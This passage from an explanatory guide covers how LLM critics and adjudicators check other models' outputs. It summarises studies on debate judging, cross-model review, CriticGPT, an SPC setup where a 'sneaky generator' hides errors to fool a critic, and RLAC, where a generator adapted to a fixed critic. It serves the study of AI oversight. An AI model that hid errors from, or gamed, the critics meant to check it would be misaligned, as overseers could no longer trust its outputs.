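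Elasky and colleagues show when a model gains from reading a critic's argument. They had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions, either after reading only the solution author's defence or after also reading an argument from a critic, based on the stronger model, that agreed or disagreed with the solution. They scored the verdicts with an F1 measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally.

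The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims independently. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to accept the critic's claims. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a builder can test for both conditions in advance by comparing the critic's accuracy with the judge's and reading the judge's explanations for signs that it checks claims independently.

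In the pairs that gained, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and rarely invented faults. This doesn't show that adversarial critics would rarely invent faults, because these critics were free to agree and weren't told to look for errors. The judges that gained also scored within 3 points of the critic, so they may have adopted its mistakes along with its insights. A critic that objected too often might have made them reject more correct solutions. Further rounds of argument changed almost nothing, so one critique followed by one judgment is probably enough.

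*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best of several model-based methods judged warnings from a company's bug-finding software with 93% to 94% accuracy. But that software finds suspicious code by fixed rules, and most of its warnings involved only short pieces of code. Agarwal points out that objections from a language model are a different problem, because the adjudicator may have learned the same misconceptions as the critic from similar training data.

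Agarwal's system guards against false objections partly by controlling what the adjudicators see. Some agents try to disprove a reported flaw after reading only the claim, without the argument for it, while another agent develops the case that the flaw is real. An agent from a different model family makes a later check. Over 31 days, the system rejected about 135 of 171 reported flaws, but Agarwal did not measure how many of the rejected reports were true.

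The agents unanimously dismissed at least one real flaw, in the colour-management library lcms2, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that an attacker would have no plausible way to deliver. The report survived only because another agent, assigned to look for other ways to trigger the flaw, found one that needed a 4.8-kilobyte file. The flaw later received an official security identifier. A single operator ran the system and revised it along the way without testing its parts separately, so it isn't clear which safeguards were effective.

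An adjudicator's rejections therefore need checking too. A builder can have a person read a random sample of them, and can let the adjudicator answer "undecided", which sends the objection to a person. For the packaging objection, the adjudicator needs little more than the shop's policy and the claim that it requires unopened packaging. If the adjudicator finds no such requirement in the policy, it should reject the objection.

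### Setting the threshold by cost

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a critic estimates the probability *p* that an output is wrong. Sending the output for repair is worthwhile on average if *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, which means that *p* must exceed

*b* / (*r* + *b*).

With *r* = 0.5, the system should attempt a repair when the probability is above 29% if *b* is 0.2, and above 44% if *b* is 0.4.

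The same reasoning gives the best value of the threshold *c*. Let W and C be the numbers of wrong and correct outputs. Under the signal detection model, the best threshold is

*c* = ln( (C × *b*) / (W × *r*) ) / *d*′.

Both critics in the example have a *d*′ of about 1.1, and there are four correct outputs for every wrong one. At *b* = 0.2, the best *c* is 0.43, close to the adversarial critic's 0.29. At *b* = 0.4, the best *c* is 1.06, almost the same as the neutral critic's 1.08. These results match the ranking in the earlier table.

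Prompt wording is too crude to set a precise threshold for acting on an objection. A score with an adjustable cut-off works better, provided the builder checks how often outputs with a given score are actually wrong. If only a quarter of the outputs scored at 70 are wrong, the system should treat that score as a 25% probability of error. The builder also needs to recalculate the cut-off whenever the generator's error rate changes.

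When an objection goes to a person instead, a false alarm wastes some of the person's time, and a miss lets an error through. The best threshold for this case comes from the same formula, with the loss from a false alarm in place of *b* and the loss from a miss that the person would have caught in place of *r*. The system can use two thresholds, a higher one for automatic repair and a lower one for sending objections to a person.

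A low threshold has limited value if the critic discriminates poorly. If a miss costs the shop 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold *c* for a critic with a *d*′ of 1.1 is −1.46. The critic would then flag 196 of the 200 wrong outputs but also 655 of the 800 correct ones, so a person would have to read 85% of the outputs. With a *d*′ of 2, the critic would flag 193 wrong outputs and 338 correct ones at its best threshold.

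## When to change the model, add tools or train the critic

Some errors persist however the critic's prompt is worded. In the earlier case, the shop's agent counts from delivery but misunderstands its date function, which counts both the first and the last day. For an item that arrives on 1 March, the function gives 31 on 31 March, so the code refuses a return that the policy allows. A critic built on the same model makes the same mistake about the function, so a builder has to change something other than the wording.

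The table compares the main options with an adversarial prompt.

| Remedy | Shared causes it may remove | What it leaves | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompt | The habit of agreeing, some misreadings | Missing knowledge | Longer reviews, usually more false objections |
| Different model | Gaps and faulty steps that only the generator's model has, preference for its own text | Errors both models make, misleading instructions | The other model's price for each review |
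| Outside evidence | Missing facts and faulty steps that a tool or document can settle | Misread requirements, unless the evidence states them | Building and running the tools |
| Trained critic | The habit of agreeing, poor skill at finding the trained kinds of error | Facts and errors the training didn't cover | A large initial cost, repeated when the generator changes much |

### A critic from a different model

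A different model may correctly interpret how the date function counts, but it would still get the same ticket. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models often make the same mistakes. An outside critic is therefore worth adding only if it catches errors that the existing critic misses.

Song tested this on ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, according to the run logs, and then planted five errors in each, such as a wrong fact or an internal contradiction. Song compared ten review arrangements, using Claude itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models. Each arrangement reviewed all 30 pieces three times, making 900 sessions, and a program matched the critics' findings to the 150 planted errors.

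The table shows six of the arrangements. Precision is the share of a critic's findings that matched a planted error, and F1 combines precision with the detection rate.

| Critic | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, work only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, work only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Same model, fresh context, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same model, same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
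| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Same model, second pass in the same conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh context's small lead over the shared conversation was not statistically significant, and neither was GPT-5.4's lead over the same model in a fresh context. Only the second pass did significantly worse than the fresh context. Its prompt told the model that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before. That wording may have led the model to omit correct findings it had already reported, so the low score doesn't show that the model searched badly.

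Combining critics from different models made a clearer difference. In the first run, the same model in a fresh context found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7%), compared with 42.7% for two fresh-context reviews by the same model, a gain of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). If the two models' misses had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors, so they still missed more of the same errors than chance predicts.

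The gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, while the same-model critic found only 37 and 29 in its other two runs. Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces with no failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. For a builder with access to a stronger critic, running it twice might work about as well as using the mixed pair. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points, from 56.7% to 58.0%.

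An outside critic can also have its own knowledge gaps. Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 unmatched findings to such gaps, and in 136 of these the critic labeled a real tool or feature as nonexistent. These numbers come from a keyword search that nobody checked by hand. In the shop's case, an outside critic might reject correct code because its training data doesn't cover a newer version of the date library.

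The best critic may depend on the kind of work. On code, the same model in a fresh context reached an F1 of 40.7%, ahead of every outside critic. On tutorials, all six outside arrangements (30.1% to 42.1%) beat all four same-model ones (17.4% to 24.5%). Each category had only ten pieces, and Song gives no margins of error for these figures.

The study has serious weaknesses. It is a single-author preprint, and the records for the same-model reviews contain no raw model output. Song excluded one same-model run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and describes the other same-model runs as unverified. The matching program could credit a finding for naming the right line even if it described the wrong problem. The program also compared findings with error descriptions in Korean, although 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were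 in English, which may have lowered the same-model score. The errors were planted, so the study doesn't show how well either critic catches Claude's natural mistakes.

Song also reanalysed older data in which models judged real errors by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed detection by only 0.5 percentage points overall. Wherever the replacement raised detection, it also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold for flagging errors would. An outside model can therefore have the same drawback as an adversarial prompt.

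A small security audit allows a rough comparison between changing the model and changing the prompt. Three models each examined two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Two reviews by the same model in different roles shared an average of 22.8% of their combined findings, compared with 15.2% for reviews by different models in the same role. Changing the model therefore varied the findings somewhat more, but nobody checked whether the findings were real flaws.

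### The direction of the pairing

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for the same 116 competitive programming problems, then review their own and each other's programs. The critic saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. Its prompt asked it to identify bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, then return either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests determined whether the final program was correct.

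| Generator | Critic | Problems solved | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.39 |
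| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.38 |

GPT-5.5's success rate rose by 12.9 percentage points when it reviewed its own drafts and by 18.1 when Claude reviewed them, so most of the benefit was available without changing the model. With Claude as the critic, GPT-5.5 solved six more problems than with self-review, but the cost of the review step roughly doubled, from about 12 to 25 cents.

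In the opposite direction, GPT-5.5 fixed no more of Claude's wrong drafts than Claude did, and it broke 13 correct ones. A different model can evidently be a worse critic than the generator itself, particularly when the generator rarely makes mistakes and the critic has many correct drafts to break.

Claude alone also solved slightly more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its critic, at about half the cost. A builder who finds a much better outside critic should therefore try it as the generator before paying for both. The critic rewrote the program itself, so these results reflect both detection and repair. The problems were also short and self-contained, and another pair of models could rank differently.

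### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, covered far more pairings, with 37 open models and nine sets of tasks. They distinguished a model checking its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. They measured the benefit as **verifier gain**:

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all answers that are correct).

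In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 800 are correct. The neutral critic accepts 760 correct and 140 wrong outputs, so 84.4% of what it accepts is correct and its verifier gain is 4.4 percentage points. The adversarial critic accepts 640 correct and 80 wrong outputs, for a gain of 8.9 points.

Verifier gain predicts the improvement when the generator retries until the critic accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, and pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more. Rejecting a correct answer only leads to another attempt in this setup, so verifier gain favours strict critics. In the shop's system, an objection leads to a repair that can break correct code, and verifier gain doesn't account for that damage.

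On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers from their own model family, and most from checking answers from other families. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves, and they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. This may be because they had already caught the easier errors while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

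Even when the generator and critic came from different families, the critic accepted more wrong answers the more the generator's solutions resembled its own. In these pairs, misses also rose as the generator's text became more predictable to the critic (a slope of 0.459), and verifier gain fell (−0.183). This fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation that judges favour low-perplexity text.

The averages probably overstate how much a strong generator gains from a critic of another family. When a strong critic checks other families, most of the answers come from weaker models and contain more errors, which are probably also easier to catch. More errors also leave more room for improvement, since verifier gain can't exceed the generator's error rate. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and came out before 2026, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

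Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on factual knowledge. A model can check a completed sudoku against a few simple rules, even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle. But to check a claim about a chemical reaction, the critic needs much the same knowledge as the generator, so a different model helps only if it has that knowledge.

### Evidence from outside the model

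A critic without tools can draw only on its weights and the text in its prompt. If neither contains correct information about how the date function counts, more reasoning can't reliably correct the error, but running the function can. The critic calls it with 1 March and 31 March and gets 31. This result contradicts the critic's assumption and is now part of the text it reads.

The critic can also look up a source instead of relying on what its model remembers. For example, the library's documentation may state that the function includes both dates. The critic can still misread the source, and the source can be out of date. For a mathematical proof written in a formal language, a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules, so it rejects a persuasive but invalid step no matter how many models accept it.

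Evidence from a tool settles only what the critic used the tool to check. Faulty code still passes tests based on the same misreading, as the agent's own tests were. Similarly, a proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement correctly represents the original problem.

A critic with access to a tool may still use it badly, as Sinha and colleagues found with o3-mini. The critic has to choose an input that exposes the fault, and an adversarial prompt can help by specifying which kinds of input to try. The critic can then use the tool to disprove some of the false objections that such a prompt produces.

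Running the code mainly requires a safe environment and extra time for each run. When the project already has tests and a way to execute them, this may take fewer resources than using a second model. It takes many more when the result depends on a live payment system, a physical experiment or a person's judgment.

### Training a critic to find errors

A developer can train a model to find faults instead of only prompting it to look for them. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether each critique caught the bug. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these ratings and used its predictions as the reward in CriticGPT's training.

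CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than programmers working alone, but longer critiques, which tended to catch more, also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers therefore sampled 28 critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *k* × (number of passages criticised).

A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which include more real bugs but also more that don't exist. Adjusting *k* is like moving the threshold, except that the predicted rating also helps select better critiques. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's output caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

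### A critic trained against hidden errors

People can't insert bugs indefinitely, and a critic may learn to recognise a fixed set of them. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates error insertion for mathematical reasoning with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the "sneaky generator", hides errors in correct solutions, and the other is the critic.

A round begins with a correct step from a solution, which the sneaky generator rewrites to contain an error. To make sure the change matters, a third model completes the solution several times from each version. The researchers keep the altered step only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. The critic then reads the solution up to that step and judges whether the step is correct. If it catches the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the sneaky generator gets −1, and the rewards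 are reversed if it doesn't.

The critic also judges unaltered correct steps during training and loses points for objecting to them, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. An adversarial prompt has no such penalty. The table shows the results on human-labelled steps from the PRM800K dataset, with *d*′ calculated from the published rates.

| Critic | Detection | False alarms | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
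| Untrained model | 81.6% | 75.9% | 0.20 |
| After initial training on labelled steps | 74.2% | 32.2% | 1.11 |
| After one round of the game | 86.1% | 40.6% | 1.32 |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 25.2% | 1.40 |

The untrained model objected to most steps, whether they were right or wrong. Training made it object less and made it much better at telling right steps from wrong ones. General requests to be suspicious did not achieve this in the experiments described earlier. Most of the improvement came from the initial training, which used human labels from the same collection. On DeltaBench, a separate set of long solutions by reasoning models, *d*′ rose from 0.26 after the initial training to 0.54 after two rounds, which is still poor.

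The game improved the critic only when the generator and critic were fairly evenly matched. When the updated sneaky generator faced the updated critic, it fooled the critic 13.2% of the time, and training on the results lowered the critic's accuracy on the ProcessBench benchmark from 76.8% to 72.0%. When the updated generator faced the older critic instead, it fooled the critic 32.5% of the time, and training on those results raised accuracy to 77.7%.

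Chen and colleagues also had the trained critic check each step as models wrote their solutions, and had the models retry any step it rejected. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.0%. On a harder competition set, a reasoning model's accuracy fell slightly, from 53.8% to 52.6%. A small critic may add little when the generator is already the stronger model. The errors one model hides on purpose may also not resemble those another makes by accident.

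### Paying only for confirmed errors

*RLAC* (2025) describes a method that trains a generator and a critic together and adds an outside check. It starts both from the same model, so they initially share all their weights. For a task *s*, the generator writes an output *a*, and the critic names one requirement *c* that *a* probably fails. An external validator then sets *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) to 1 if the output meets the requirement and to 0 if it doesn't. The training objective is

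max over generators, min over critics, of the average of *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*).

The reasoning is that an output is fully correct only if it meets the requirement it is most likely to fail. A good enough critic can find that requirement, so the validator doesn't have to check all of them.

In the experiment with short biographies, one round worked as follows:

1. The generator wrote ten biographies of the same person.
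2. The critic picked a sentence in each and stated the claim it considered false, in at most eight words.
3. The validator checked that the claim really appeared in the biography, then compared it with Wikipedia.
4. If the claim was false, the critic earned 1 and the generator 0. If it was true, or the critic had made it up, the generator earned 1 and the critic 0.
5. Training made the generator more likely to write biographies like those that had survived, and the critic more likely to raise objections like those that the validator had confirmed.

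For code, the critic proposed a test input and the validator ran it. In both cases, the critic received no reward for inventing an error. This addresses the main weakness of an adversarial prompt, which calls for objections but provides no way to check them.

With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed about 439,000 validator calls, compared with 77,000. The gains in code were smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score over several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran about 40 times as many tests.

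When random verdicts replaced the validator's, the biographies ended up slightly less accurate than before training, so the outside evidence was essential. When the critic stayed fixed while the generator learned, the share of its code tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. With a critic that kept learning, the share stayed above 39%. The generator had evidently adapted to the fixed critic, and the same could happen when training a generator against a single adversarial prompt.

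The results measure the generator's improvement, so they don't show how well the trained critic would work as a reviewer. *RLAC* requires the critic to name an error even in flawless work, and most of the critic's code tests exposed no error. A builder who used such a critic after training would still need the validator to filter its objections.

Many builders also can't train a critic, because they can't change the weights of the commercial model they use. Builders who can train one need a large supply of tasks and a reliable validator. If they have a reliable validator, it may be simpler to run it on every output. A trained critic is more useful when each validator check takes a lot of time or money and the critic can pick out the few outputs worth checking.

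### An order for trying the remedies

A builder should first collect real errors that the adversarial critic missed, then check whether the model repeats each one in fresh attempts with clearly stated requirements. For errors that disappear, clearer requirements or a better list of expected cases will take less work than any other remedy.

If errors persist, the critic should next get outside evidence wherever a program or document can settle the question. This evidence can correct a mistake that every available model makes. The shop would let its critic run the function and read the library's documentation, which would expose the counting error without a second model.

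The next thing to try is a different model as the critic, mainly for errors that tools can't check at low cost. The builder should measure how many of the existing critic's missed errors the new model catches and how much correct work it rejects, then compare it with a second run of the existing critic at similar cost. If the new model is clearly stronger, the comparison should also include two reviews by that model and a run where it generates the work alone.

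Training the critic comes last because it costs the most and fits the critic to particular kinds of error. It makes sense for an organisation that reviews a lot of similar work and can confirm errors independently, if the critic still misses the same errors after the other remedies have been tried. The training data should include correct work as well as real errors by the current generator. After each major change to the generator, the organisation has to test the critic again and possibly retrain it.
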